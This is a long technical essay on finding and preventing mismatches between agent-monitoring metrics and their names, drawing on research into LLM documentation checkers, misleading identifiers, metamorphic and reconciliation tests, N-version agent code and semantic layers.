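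Xu and colleagues compared several prompts on 52 Python functions that two of them had already labeled by hand. They used F1, a score that combines precision with recall, the share of real errors that the tool flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The published rates imply that 6 of the 52 functions had an error. A plain prompt flagged 49 functions, including all 6, for a precision of 0.12, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.22. DocPrism flagged 7 functions, 5 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.77. (The paper prints a recall of 0.71, which doesn't fit its F1.) With so few errors, missing one more would have lowered DocPrism's F1 to 0.67.

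Telling the model to ignore omissions didn't work. It still flagged 98 percent of the functions when the prompt defined the three kinds of problem and asked for only the first two. When the model had to label each problem by kind so that a program could delete the omissions, it flagged 39 to 48 percent, partly because it labeled some omissions as conflicts. DocPrism's separate yes-or-no questions brought the share down to 14 percent.

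A larger test covered 1,991 functions from 20 popular open-source projects in four programming languages. Plain prompts flagged 90 to 97 percent of them, while DocPrism flagged 17 percent, or 337 functions. The researchers read all 337 and confirmed an error in 211, a precision of 0.63. Those 211 are 11 percent of all the functions tested, which is a conservative estimate of how often code and documentation conflict, because nobody checked the functions that DocPrism did not flag. About three quarters of the confirmed errors concerned what the function does, and most of the others were wrong types or parameter lists.

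Checking a warning took the researchers 5 to 15 minutes. If a team had 200 metrics and DocPrism flagged the same 17 percent, someone would need about 3 to 8.5 hours to check the 34 warnings.

About a third of the false alarms occurred because the model couldn't see a function that the code relied on. Metrics often rely on such functions, for instance to decide whether a task succeeded, so a checker needs to see their code too.

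Deleting omissions is also riskier for metrics than for most functions. If the code for a "task success rate" leaves out timeouts and crashes, a model could reasonably class this as a detail the description doesn't mention, and DocPrism would then delete it. A checker for metrics should keep any omission that concerns part of the metric's definition.

The missing check for redundancy in Bob's `retry_depth` would be easier to catch, because DocPrism's first question asks about that kind of fault.

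### How names mislead the reader

DocPrism shows the model a function's name along with its code, which is a weakness because a misleading name can change how a model interprets the code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by changing the names in functions without changing what the functions do. They tested the original names, near-synonyms, neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and misleading names taken from an unrelated function.

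In the test most like a mislabelled metric, a model saw two descriptions and a function with misleading names taken from another function. One description was correct, and the other described the function that the names came from. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
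| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could work out what the code did without help from the names. The same three models scored 20 to 25 points lower with misleading names, and GPT-3.5-turbo did little better than guessing.

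The models also wrote code to fit the names. One unfinished function was meant to calculate the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Its first line already calculated the mean. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo ignored that line and completed the function to compare the counts of even and odd numbers.

Shen and colleagues also changed one name at a time and had models summarize the code. Summary quality dropped most when they changed the function's own name, although that name usually appears only once. This matters for metrics because the function that computes a metric is often named after it.

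The researchers warned some models that the names might have changed and asked them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. Several summaries improved, but they were still worse than summaries of code with its original names.

Names had much less influence when the question was narrower. When the models had to give the type of a single variable, such as a number or a list, renaming it changed their accuracy by about three points at most. This was an easy test, because the answer was always evident from the surrounding code. Still, the result suggests that it is safer to ask "Which records does the code count in the denominator?" than "What does this metric measure?"

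All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may be harder to mislead. But *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found a similar pattern in a small model from 2025 that reasons before it answers, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters. When asked to predict the output of short programs, the model was right 64 percent of the time with original or meaningless names and 52 percent with misleading ones. In an earlier study, 50 computer science students did the same task, and misleading names lowered their accuracy only from 40 to 38 percent. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, but that result is based on a small number of answers.

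### A newer model that knew better

Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, could recognize wrong names as long as the code was readable. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave it a program that simulates forces between the points of a diagram. Some names were wrong, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes points apart. Claude corrected them by following the mathematics, though Guzmán Lorenzo ran each of these tests only once.

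The result was different when the code was scrambled and Claude had to restore it to a readable form. In one experiment, Claude kept the wrong names in all 12 runs. It was instructed to check the names in nine of these runs, and in three of the nine it was also warned that someone might have chosen the names to mislead. Claude took longer when asked to check the names.

Claude often seemed able to identify what the code did, even when it gave the wrong name. In 15 of 17 runs, it wrote a correct comment, such as "repulsion force strength", in the same response as the wrong name. Guzmán Lorenzo scored these comments without a second rater and knew which names were wrong, so the exact count is uncertain.

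Asking Claude for a fresh version of the program instead of a restored one worked much better than a warning. When Guzmán Lorenzo did this, the wrong name `attraction` remained in one of five runs, and a second wrong name remained in none. In a pathfinding program, no wrong names remained in any of five runs. The fresh versions kept all the formulas and settings that Guzmán Lorenzo checked, so Claude had not avoided the wrong names by writing a different program.

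Few teams scramble the code behind their dashboards, so the tests on readable code are closer to ordinary use. But the correct comments next to wrong names show that a model can understand a calculation without correcting its name. A reviewer who asks only for corrected code could miss what the model has worked out about the calculation.

### Hiding the name

These results suggest keeping the description of the code separate from the judgement of its name:

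1. Collect all the code that produces the metric, including database queries and any functions it relies on.
2. Replace the metric's name, and other names that hint at it, with neutral placeholders. Remove the description and comments.
3. Have a person or a model in a new session describe the calculation: what event it counts, in what unit, for which population and time window, with what formula, and how it treats missing data.
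4. Give this description to a second reader, together with the metric's real name and description but without the code. The second reader decides whether the calculation fits any reasonable definition of the name.

With the names hidden, the code for the average time to fix a bug looks like this:

```python
rows = [r for r in records if r.closed_at]
value = mean((r.closed_at - r.opened_at).days for r in rows)
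```

A careful reader of the code would describe the metric as "the average number of whole days between opening and closing, for all records with a closing date". A second reader who compares that description with the name "average time to fix a bug" can ask whether every closed report is a fixed bug, and what happens to reports that are still open. The second reader may not think of the first question without knowing that teams also close duplicates. But the description at least shows that the metric includes every record with a closing date.

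The same procedure would expose Facebook's average viewing time, because the description would show that the total and the count cover different plays.

Data field names such as `closed_at` have to stay, because the code makes little sense without them. They can also mislead, so a reader should write "records whose status is 'success'" instead of "successful tasks".

The four detectors that invented names were an early form of this procedure, because they also analyzed the code before considering the existing name. Their poor results suggest that this procedure could also perform poorly, but they reduced each function to a few words and compared those words mechanically. A full description keeps details such as the denominator, and a language model or a person can recognize synonyms when comparing the description with the name.

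Hiding names can also cause false alarms. In another test by Shen and colleagues, models judged whether a single description matched a function. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77 percent of the correct descriptions when it saw the original names, but 59 percent when it saw placeholders. A team could reduce this problem by having the code described twice, once with the names and once without, and looking most closely at metrics whose descriptions differ.

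Xu and colleagues, Shen and colleagues and Guzmán Lorenzo all studied general-purpose code, and none of them tested this procedure on metrics. A team could run a small test by writing several versions of one metric, such as the seven calculations of a "task success rate" in the earlier table, and counting how many of the wrong ones the readers catch. The test should also include a realistic proportion of correct metrics, because the older detectors looked acceptable until Wang and colleagues tested them with a realistic mix.

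Someone who only reads the code, however carefully, will miss errors that depend on the data. Without seeing the name of the "failed tasks" metric, a reader would describe it as "the number of records whose status is 'failed'", which fits the name exactly. But the log marks failures with the word "error", which the code doesn't show. To find that out, someone has to look at the log or run the code on records that contain a known failure.

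## Finding a mismatch by running the code

Running a metric uses everything it depends on, including the log's real labels and any functions that a reader of the code can't see. The hard part is knowing what the result should be, and four kinds of check help with this. A known-answer test uses data small enough to count by hand. A metamorphic test compares two results of the same code, a reconciliation compares totals that have to agree, and an independent recomputation compares the code's result with that of a second program.

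### Known-answer tests

For a known-answer test, someone makes up a few records, works out the right value by hand and then runs the code on them. Bob's `retry_depth` is a good example to test because the faulty lines and their repair are public. The original code counted every call that used the same tool as the previous call, whereas the repaired code counts such a call only if the previous one failed.

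In the tests below, every command goes through one tool and the streak starts at zero. The correct values follow from Bob's original description, "consecutive redundant re-calls of the same tool".

| Commands | Right value | Original code | Repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five different commands, all successful | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A failed test run, then a directory listing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same directory listing twice, both successful | 1 | 1 | 0 |

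The repair removed the fault that Bob had noticed, but the code still counts an unrelated command after a failure as a retry. It also now misses the repeated listing, which the original code counted correctly, because no error came before it.

Bob checked the repair on eight real sessions, but this check could not have exposed the two remaining faults. When no call has failed, the repaired code can only return zero, and a count of calls after failures naturally rises with the number of failures.

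Code that compared both the tool and the arguments of each call would pass all three tests. ActiveViam, which makes data-analysis software, documents such a limit on how many times in a row a prompt to its AI chat can repeat exactly the same tool call.

To write down the right value, the developer also has to decide exactly what the metric counts. Suppose an agent mistypes a command, then reruns it with the typo fixed. Many people would call that a retry even though the two commands differ, so the developer has to choose between 0 and 1. Bob rewrote the description of `retry_depth` along with the code, but the post doesn't quote the new wording. If the new description covers only calls that follow a failure, 0 is the right value for the repeated listing, but then the metric can't reveal that kind of loop.

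The post also leaves out the line that resets the streak, and that line needs its own test. Suppose one command fails and succeeds on the second try, and then another command does the same. The longest streak is 1, but code that never reset the count would give 2.

A known-answer test covers only the situations in its data. For example, the six wrong calculations of "task success rate" described earlier can be tested on seven tasks done correctly and three done incorrectly, where the right value is 70 percent. The two calculations that count every finished task as a success give 100 percent, so the test exposes them. The other four give 70 percent because the data contains no timeouts, crashes, retries, missing days or second group of tasks. A useful test includes at least one of each.

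Made-up records can also repeat the developer's mistake. If a developer wrongly believes that the log marks failures as "failed", the test data will use that word and the code will pass. To test the whole route from the log to the panel, a team can deliberately make a real agent fail and check that the count goes up by one.

### Right answers from wrong queries

A metric can also pass a known-answer test by luck. A database query that wrongly includes trial accounts still gives the right number for any data without them.

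*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) looked for such cases among 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark that supplies a reference query for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote queries in three ways: directly, after a short summary of the operations, or after a structured plan that listed the tables, filters and formula. A program then compared each answer with the reference answer. It also compared each query's filters, joins, grouping and other operations with those of the reference query.

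| How the model wrote the query | Correct answers | Correct answers whose query failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| After a summary | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| After a plan | 24 | 11 (46%) |

With so few correct answers, the differences between the three methods could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for direct queries runs from about 32 to 77 percent. The check can also reject a query that is a valid alternative to the reference, so the true share of lucky answers may be much lower.

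The checker seems to miss errors as well. Of the 122 queries it passed across the three methods, 91 gave an answer that differed from the reference. Either many of these queries were wrong in ways the checker did not detect, or the comparison of answers was too strict.

One remedy is to run the same query on several databases with different contents, as earlier researchers did to evaluate generated queries. A query without the filter for trial accounts will return a wrong result on any database that contains such accounts.

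### Rules that need no right answer

A metamorphic test alters the input in a known way and checks that the result changes, or stays the same, as it should. It works on a month of real data that nobody could count by hand. Three rules suit a success rate:

- Doubling every record, with new task numbers for the copies, changes nothing.
- Reordering the records changes nothing.
- Adding a failed task cannot raise the rate.

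Doubling the data exposes code that divides by a fixed number of planned tasks. It also exposes code that adds a constant to its counts, as the original ROUGE package seemed to do. In the earlier example of a summary that shares none of nine word pairs, doubling the data would change the score from 1/10 to 1/19. Reordering the rows exposes code that takes the last row for each task as its final result, which gives wrong results when rows arrive late.

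These rules miss most of the six wrong success rates. The only one that breaks a rule is the version that counts every finished task as a success and divides by all tasks. If the added failure is a task that finished with a wrong result, this rate rises from 80 to 80.02 percent. If the added failure is a timeout, even this version passes. The other five need more specific rules:

| What the code does | Rule that exposes it |
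|---|---|
| Leaves timeouts and crashes out of the total | Adding a timeout lowers the rate |
| Counts every finished task and leaves out all others | Adding a wrong result lowers the rate |
| Divides by attempts instead of tasks | Another failed attempt at a failed task changes nothing |
| Averages the rates of two groups | Moving a task to the other group changes nothing |
| Fills missing days with 100% | Removing a day with an average success rate changes nothing |

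However, writing a rule about timeouts requires thinking of them first, and an agent that overlooked them in the code may well overlook them in the rules.

Metamorphic tests also tend to miss a constant factor. JPMorgan's spreadsheet halved every relative change in a default rate. Swapping the old and new rates should reverse the sign of the result, and multiplying both by ten should leave it unchanged. The faulty formula passes both tests. Checking it against one known answer, such as 40 percent for a rise from 2 to 3 percent, would have exposed the error.

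Facebook's average viewing time would have failed a simple test that checks whether adding a one-second play lowers an average of several seconds. In the earlier example with ten plays, adding a one-second play would change Facebook's result from 64 / 6 to 65 / 6, raising the "average" from 10.7 to 10.8 seconds.

Rules have to suit the metric. Order matters for `retry_depth`, so reordering the calls can correctly change its value. A better rule is that the metric should fall to zero if someone edits a session so that no two commands are alike. Under the original code, the session that scored 117 would still have scored 117 after this edit. The repaired code would also break the rule in any session where a failed command is followed by another command through the same tool.

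### Totals that must agree

Every task that starts must succeed, fail or still be unfinished, so a team can check that

tasks started = successes + failures + unfinished tasks

Suppose 1,000 tasks start, 700 succeed and 300 fail. If the "failed tasks" metric looks for the wrong word in the log and reports zero, the success and failure counts add up to only 700. Anyone who compares that sum with the number of tasks started can see that something is wrong, even without thinking about the metrics' labels.

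For a success rate, this check requires the counts behind the percentage. It exposes four of the six wrong calculations from the earlier example:

- Leaving out timeouts and crashes accounts for only 800 of the 1,000 tasks.
- The version that always gives 100 percent also accounts for only 800.
- Dividing by attempts produces 1,400 outcomes for 1,000 tasks.
- Two days of lost records leave 200 tasks unexplained.

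The check misses tasks counted in the wrong category. Code that counts the 100 wrong results as successes reports 800 successes and 200 failures, which still add up to 1,000. The check also misses the error of averaging two groups' rates, because that error is in the formula and leaves the counts correct.

To check that successes, failures and unfinished tasks add up to the number of tasks started, the numbers have to come from separate records. If the code calculates unfinished tasks by subtracting successes and failures from the total, the sum always matches. The number of tasks started should also come from somewhere other than the log of results, such as the program that hands out the tasks. Otherwise a task that never reached the log is missing from both the total and the counts being added, so the check can't detect it.

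*Three Monitors That Lied To Me Today*, another post by Bob, describes a ledger that should have recorded every time the system shortened a tool's long output. The ledger recorded nothing when the output was long enough to trigger automatic compaction, which was the usual case, so it missed more than 99 percent of these events. Bob warns that the existence of a log's folder doesn't prove that events are reaching the log. Comparing the number of ledger entries with the number of shortened outputs in the traces would have exposed the gap.

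### A second program from the same definition

In an independent recomputation, a person or an agent writes a second program from the metric's written definition and the raw events, without seeing the existing code. The team then compares the two programs' results on real data. This can expose faults in the formula that don't affect the totals, such as averaging two groups' rates instead of calculating one rate from their combined totals.

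Running the code can also find errors too small to look odd. *When Your Quality Metric Lies to You* (Bob, 2026) describes a script for the "closed-loop rate", the share of sessions that leave behind lasting feedback such as lessons or updated tasks. Two small bugs had made the rate about 10 percentage points too low for weeks. Bob runs more than 80 sessions a day, so a correct recount of one day would have found about eight more of these sessions than the script did.

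If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong or the definition is unclear. They may share a mistake even if they agree. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write a program from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 working versions written by five agent systems in three programming languages, and ran each version on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

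Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different programming languages, and in 81 of the pairs both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was geometric. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The share with no failures rose only from 56 percent for single versions to 68 percent for trios, because many trios contained at least two versions with the same mistake.

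Using different models improves a vote among programs more than using different languages or prompts does, according to Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They tested programs written by 12 models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30 percent of the possible improvement.

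### Tests generated from the description

Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, combine tests with a second program to find functions that don't match their documentation. Their tool works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the behavior that the documentation promises and writes tests for it, about eight per function.
2. The tool runs the tests on the existing code and stops if they all pass.
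3. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation.
4. The tool runs the same tests on the new version. It reports a mismatch only if the new version passes a test that the existing code fails, and passes every test that the existing code passes.

One mismatch was in a function that checks whether a text starts with any of several words. The function was documented as ignoring capitalization, but it did not. The comparison happens several functions deeper, so someone who read only this function would probably miss the error. A test that looks for "hell" at the start of "HELLO World!" reveals the error immediately.

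Kiecker and colleagues tested CASCADE on 71 Java functions whose documentation developers had later corrected, along with the corrected versions. It flagged 17 functions, 15 of which had wrong documentation, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. If the tool had reported every failed test without writing a second version, it would have found 41 errors but raised 27 false alarms. When only one function in ten had wrong documentation, precision fell to 0.39.

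Kiecker and colleagues also ran CASCADE, mostly with an older model, on current open-source projects. In the nine projects where it found real mismatches, 30 of its 74 warnings were correct. They considered 17 of the 30 too minor to report. They reported the other 13, and developers have since fixed 10. The overall share of correct warnings may be lower, because these counts leave out the projects where CASCADE found no real mismatches.

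CASCADE could have caught the original fault in `retry_depth`. The description mentions "redundant" calls, so a model might well have written a test with several different commands and an expected value of zero. When a metric has only a name, the model has much less information for writing a test.

The test with equal numbers of good and bad documentation produced two false alarms. In both, the documentation left something unspecified, and the generated tests and the generated code made the same wrong assumption about it.

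### When the tests share the mistake

An agent that misreads a request can write a wrong metric and then a test that requires the wrong value. Konstantinou and colleagues found that a model's tests catch fewer faults when it writes them in the same session as its faulty code.

Models that could see the faulty code still wrote less effective tests than models that could not, even when the researchers had them reason step by step or answer questions about their tests. On one benchmark, tests written from deliberately vague descriptions, without the code, caught 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with the full description and the code.

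The weak point seems to be the expected value rather than the choice of input. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), researchers gave models inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the right behavior. The tests the models wrote still caught at most about 30 percent of the faults. So a team can gain a lot by having a person work out the expected values, even if an agent writes the rest of the test.

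A detailed definition can help a model get those values right. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), one Claude model wrote tests for small Python functions written by several Claude models, including itself. In one comparison, its tests caught all 30 faulty functions when it had the specification as a list of rules, 27 when it had the same content as a paragraph, and 2 when it planned its tests without the specification. In the main experiment, tests based on the rules never rejected correct code, while tests based on the short original request rejected 33 percent of it.

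Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose requests left out important special cases, and the rules named many of these cases, which probably explains much of the effect. But the advantage was just as clear on six tasks based on published standards, such as the check digit in a book's ISBN. With the rules, the tests for these six tasks caught every fault, compared with 32 percent without them. For a metric that averages the time to fix a bug, a rule that duplicates don't count as fixes would lead directly to a test that includes a duplicate report.

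An agent can also invent requirements. Haeri and Ghelichi tested general properties on random inputs, a method similar to metamorphic rules. It caught 28 of the 30 faults but enforced properties that the specification did not contain. Someone therefore has to compare an agent's metamorphic rules with the metric's definition before relying on them.

Independent tests also take time, because a tester and a programmer can disagree without either being wrong. For *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), researchers had language models write Python libraries from specifications, then ran human-written tests the models had not seen. A library for retrying failed operations passed 7 of 36 tests, and one for locking files passed none of 13. Each library was valid by its own specification, which had allowed different parameter names and ways of using the code.

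Metric definitions leave choices open, such as which time zone decides when a day ends or whether a cancelled task counts as a failure. If a definition leaves open three choices with two options each, two programmers who choose at random will agree on all three only one time in eight. When their programs give different results, someone has to decide what the metric means before the difference can show an error in either program.

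## Preventing mismatches with shared definitions

When programmers disagree about how a metric should treat time zones or cancelled tasks, their team can decide once and record the decision in a semantic layer, a shared file or service that holds the one approved formula for each named metric. Companies use semantic layers mainly for business reports, and the studies below all tested them on questions about business or public data. None of the studies measured whether a semantic layer prevents wrong metrics in monitoring code.

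### From a name to a query

Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, gives an example from invented data about car dealers. Lightly rewritten, the entry for revenue from repairs is:

```yaml
service_revenue:
  grain: repair_order_line
  expression: SUM(labor_amount + parts_amount)
  time_column: close_date
  required_filters: order CLOSED, customer RETAIL, line POSTED, dealer ACTIVE
```

The grain is what one row represents, here a single line on a repair order. The time column assigns each repair to the month the dealer closed the order. The filters determine which repairs are included.

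Suppose a manager asks for June's service revenue by region. With some semantic layers, the agent doesn't write a database query at all. It submits a short request, which might look like this in the format that Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, describe:

```json
{"metrics": ["service_revenue"],
 "filters": ["month = 2026-06"],
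 "group_by": ["region"]}
```

Fixed software then looks up the entry, adds the four filters, joins the necessary tables and writes the query. The agent can still pick the wrong metric, but it can't forget a filter or change the formula.

GROUND's layer also lists metrics that have no approved formula. Its entry for customer lifetime value is "Not defined in the semantic layer. Do not invent a formula." An agent asked about customer lifetime value should decline to answer.

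### Definitions that the model only reads

The simplest semantic layer is a document that the model reads along with the question, and nothing forces the model to follow it. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested such a document on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model answered 99 questions about a retailer's data twice, once with only a list of the tables and columns and once with about 9,000 characters of definitions as well. The definitions raised accuracy from between 45.5 and 50.5 percent, depending on the model, to between 67.7 and 68.7 percent.

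Many of the errors the document prevented were silent. One table recorded each product's stock every day, and models without the document often added up all the days, which overstated the stock about a thousandfold. The data also ended in 2009, so a query for "last quarter" that counted back from today found nothing.

Opus answered 22 questions correctly only when it had the document, and 5 only when it didn't. Even with the document, about 30 percent of the answers were wrong, many of them on questions about quantities that the document didn't define, such as percentiles. A Claude model graded the answers. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer.

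The paper also mentions an experiment in which an agent had to look up equivalent definitions with tools and did no better than models with no definitions. The paper gives few details, but the result suggests that a team should put the definitions in a coding agent's instructions instead of relying on the agent to search for them.

### Software that writes or checks the query

dbt Labs sells a semantic layer in which software writes the query. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (2026), Ganz and Perigaud of dbt Labs compared it with models that wrote their own queries in SQL, the standard database language. They ran 11 questions about an insurance company 20 times each. Three of the questions needed joins between tables that the layer couldn't express.

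| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, own queries | GPT-5.3 Codex, own queries | Either model with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 within the layer's scope | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% |
| 3 outside it | 70.0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% |

The overall lead of 8 points combines two large, opposite differences. The layer correctly answered every question within its scope but none of the three outside it. For those three, it returned an error message, whereas a model that writes its own query usually fails by giving a believable wrong number, which is much harder to notice on a dashboard than an empty panel.

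Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model prepare three new tables that let the layer cover all 11 questions. Accuracy with the layer rose to 98.2 percent for Sonnet and 100 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex. The new tables also helped when the models wrote their own queries, with Sonnet reaching 90.0 percent and GPT-5.3 Codex 84.1 percent. For Sonnet, the new tables raised accuracy by about 25 points without the semantic layer, and the layer added another 8.

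*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) reports a test on 38 questions from the same insurance benchmark, with three runs each. A system in which the model could only choose from approved options was right on all three runs for 37 questions, compared with 21 for a model that wrote its own queries. The restricted system gave no wrong numbers in 114 runs and declined to answer once. But Ai developed the software while looking at the benchmark. The model that wrote its own queries also didn't receive the approved definitions, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the software from that of the definitions.

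In GROUND, the model reads a document of metric definitions and writes its own query, and a program then compares the query with the approved formula, filters and joins. If the program finds a violation, the model gets up to three chances to correct the query or decline to answer. Pillai, who works at Cox Automotive, tested four setups with Claude Opus 4.8 on 82 answerable questions about the invented car dealers. The model got none right with only the tables, 50 percent with the metric definitions added, and 95.1 percent with GROUND.

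The model had no information about which filters the company requires, so the zero should count less against it. On 40 questions about real vehicle-safety data, with answers that Pillai wrote by hand, accuracy was 65 percent with only the tables, 68 percent with the definitions and 100 percent with GROUND. Three later runs of GROUND on the same questions each scored about 97 percent.

On the car-dealer questions, GROUND gave 37 more correct answers than the setup with definitions alone, but its checks sent back queries for only 9 questions. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other information that only GROUND received, such as the approved joins, the rules for dates and the limits on which dealers each user may see.

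### What approval does not settle

An approved formula can be wrong. Suppose the team in the earlier example approves "average days between opening and closing, for all closed reports" as its time to fix a bug. Every panel and weekly summary will then give 1.5 days instead of 2. Without a semantic layer, a second programmer might have left out the duplicates, and the disagreement would have exposed the problem. Ai acknowledges that the system's guarantees are "not a proof of business correctness".

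A correct formula can also fail if the values it looks for don't match how the data is stored. An early version of GROUND answered a question about profit in the fourth quarter of 2025 with a query that passed every check but returned nothing, because it looked for "Q4 2025" and the table stored the quarter as "2025-Q4". Pillai fixed this by adding to the layer a rule that queries must select dates by range. The "failed tasks" metric has the same fault, so a team still needs to run each approved definition on real records.

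New metrics are a bigger gap, because agents invent them all the time. No approved definition of `retry_depth` existed when Bob added it to the panel. Pillai tested models on 40 difficult questions, 16 of which asked for plausible metrics that were neither defined nor listed as undefined. When one question asked for a year-over-year change, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a growth formula on all three runs, even with GROUND. Across the 40 questions, GROUND reduced the rate of invented or altered formulas from 48 to 70 percent without definitions to 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the model.

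An agent can also use a semantic layer but write its own query, and the software doesn't check what the agent adds. Kim and colleagues' agent answered 94.15 percent of 547 database tasks correctly, but it used the layer mainly to find the right columns and joins. It wrote the final query itself because the layer's request format can't express many complex calculations.

A team could let agents write the missing definitions, as Ganz and Perigaud did with the three new tables. An agent that misunderstands "fixed" would write its mistake into the official definition, so a person should review each new entry before other programs use it.

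### Asking what to measure first

To judge a new definition, a reviewer needs to know what the metric is for, and people often leave that out. *Litmus*, a 2026 paper by Gupta, Gupta and colleagues at PwC in the US, cites a survey of 110 papers on text generation that gave no reason for 76.9 percent of their uses of automatic metrics. The team built a tool, also called Litmus, that asks for the reason before it chooses a metric.

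Litmus reads the source code of an AI system and maps its parts. It then asks the people who run the system about choices that the code can't settle, such as whether an answer of "insufficient evidence" counts as a success or a failure. Their reply determines whether the team should worry about a fall or a rise in the rate of such answers. Litmus records each reply as a condition that the final metrics have to meet.

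A language model also challenges draft metrics. For a system that answers scientific questions, Litmus drafted 77 metrics and reviewed 57 of them. It passed 36, flagged 10 and rejected 11, and it kept the other 20 without review. One rejected metric was meant to measure the precision of search results, but Litmus had attached it to a component that only extracts text from PDF files, so there were no search results to measure.

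Gupta and colleagues compared Litmus's metrics with those from four automatic alternatives on three systems. They measured how well each tool's scores ranked outputs by quality by correlating the scores with separate quality labels. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table gives this correlation for individual metrics and for all of a tool's metrics combined into one score.

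| System | Individual metrics: Litmus | Individual metrics: best alternative | Combined score: Litmus | Combined score: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting financial accounts | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Answering scientific questions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Assessing audit risk | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Litmus came first each time, but its only large lead was on the combined score for scientific questions. Even there, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (0.43 to 0.93 for Litmus and 0.24 to 0.63 for the best alternative), because the test had only 58 answers. For the other two systems, a language model supplied the quality labels. The researchers also counted how many known failure modes each tool's metrics covered. Litmus had a clear lead on the financial accounts, even when limited to eight metrics, the same number as its main rival. On the other two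 systems, it only tied with the best alternative, even with all its metrics.

PwC already uses Litmus on client projects, but Gupta and colleagues say this doesn't show that it is better than designing metrics by hand. They have not tested whether people's answers to its questions lead to better metrics. A team could still easily borrow the questions, for example by requiring an agent to state what a metric is for, and whether higher or lower values are better, before writing any code.

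### Names and versions

A definition helps dashboard readers only if they can connect it to the number they see. A talk at the SoCal Linux Expo in 2026 gave the example of a count that might include failed requests or retries, or might cover only successes. Often the only way to find out is to read the source code.

The two main open-source monitoring projects disagree about whether a metric's name should include its unit. Prometheus' *Metric and label naming* recommends putting the unit at the end, as in `http_request_duration_seconds`, because people often see a metric in a plain configuration file, such as an alert rule, where no description is visible. Without units in the names, two metrics called `process_cpu`, one in seconds and one in milliseconds, could also collide. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics semantic conventions* recommends leaving the unit out if the metadata already includes it,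 but allows it where it adds meaning, and prioritizes understandable names above everything else. Prometheus' rule is safer for a panel that shows only names.

It also helps to include what the metric counts in its name. `task_success_ratio` and `attempt_success_ratio` are hard to confuse, whereas `success_rate` could mean either. Giving each term a fixed meaning helps too. In OpenTelemetry's *Naming*, "usage" always means an amount used, and "utilization" always means the fraction of a limit that is used.

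Prometheus also offers a quick test of whether a metric mixes different things. Either the sum or the average across all its categories should be meaningful. By this test, one metric can hold the capacities of several queues, but not a queue's capacity together with its current length.

A metric should get a new name when its meaning changes, so that readers don't mistake the effect of the new calculation for a real improvement or decline. OpenTelemetry forbids two metrics from sharing a name and tells developers to mark an old metric as deprecated instead of removing it. An earlier version of its rules also barred developers from giving a renamed metric's old name to a new metric. OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Stability* always allows developers to add metrics, because additions don't break existing dashboards.

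Version numbers record changes that a name can't show. Slides from SoCal Linux Expo's *Your Telemetry Has a Story* (2026) recommend treating telemetry like a public programming interface that other people's software depends on. Every record should link to the version of the definitions that applied when the program produced it. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can compare a new version with the old one and flag breaking changes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Observability by Design*, it can also check whether a running program's telemetry matches the definitions. These checks cover what the definitions spell out, such as names and units. If someone changes the code that decides which bugs count as fixed, the name and unit stay the same and the check may well pass.

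If the team corrects its time to fix a bug, the new entry could look like this:

```yaml
fixed_bug_open_time_days:
  purpose: shows whether users wait longer for fixes (lower is better)
  event: a report closed with the resolution "fixed"
  excludes: duplicates, rejected reports, reports still open
  window: reports closed in the last 30 days
  formula: mean(closed_at - opened_at)
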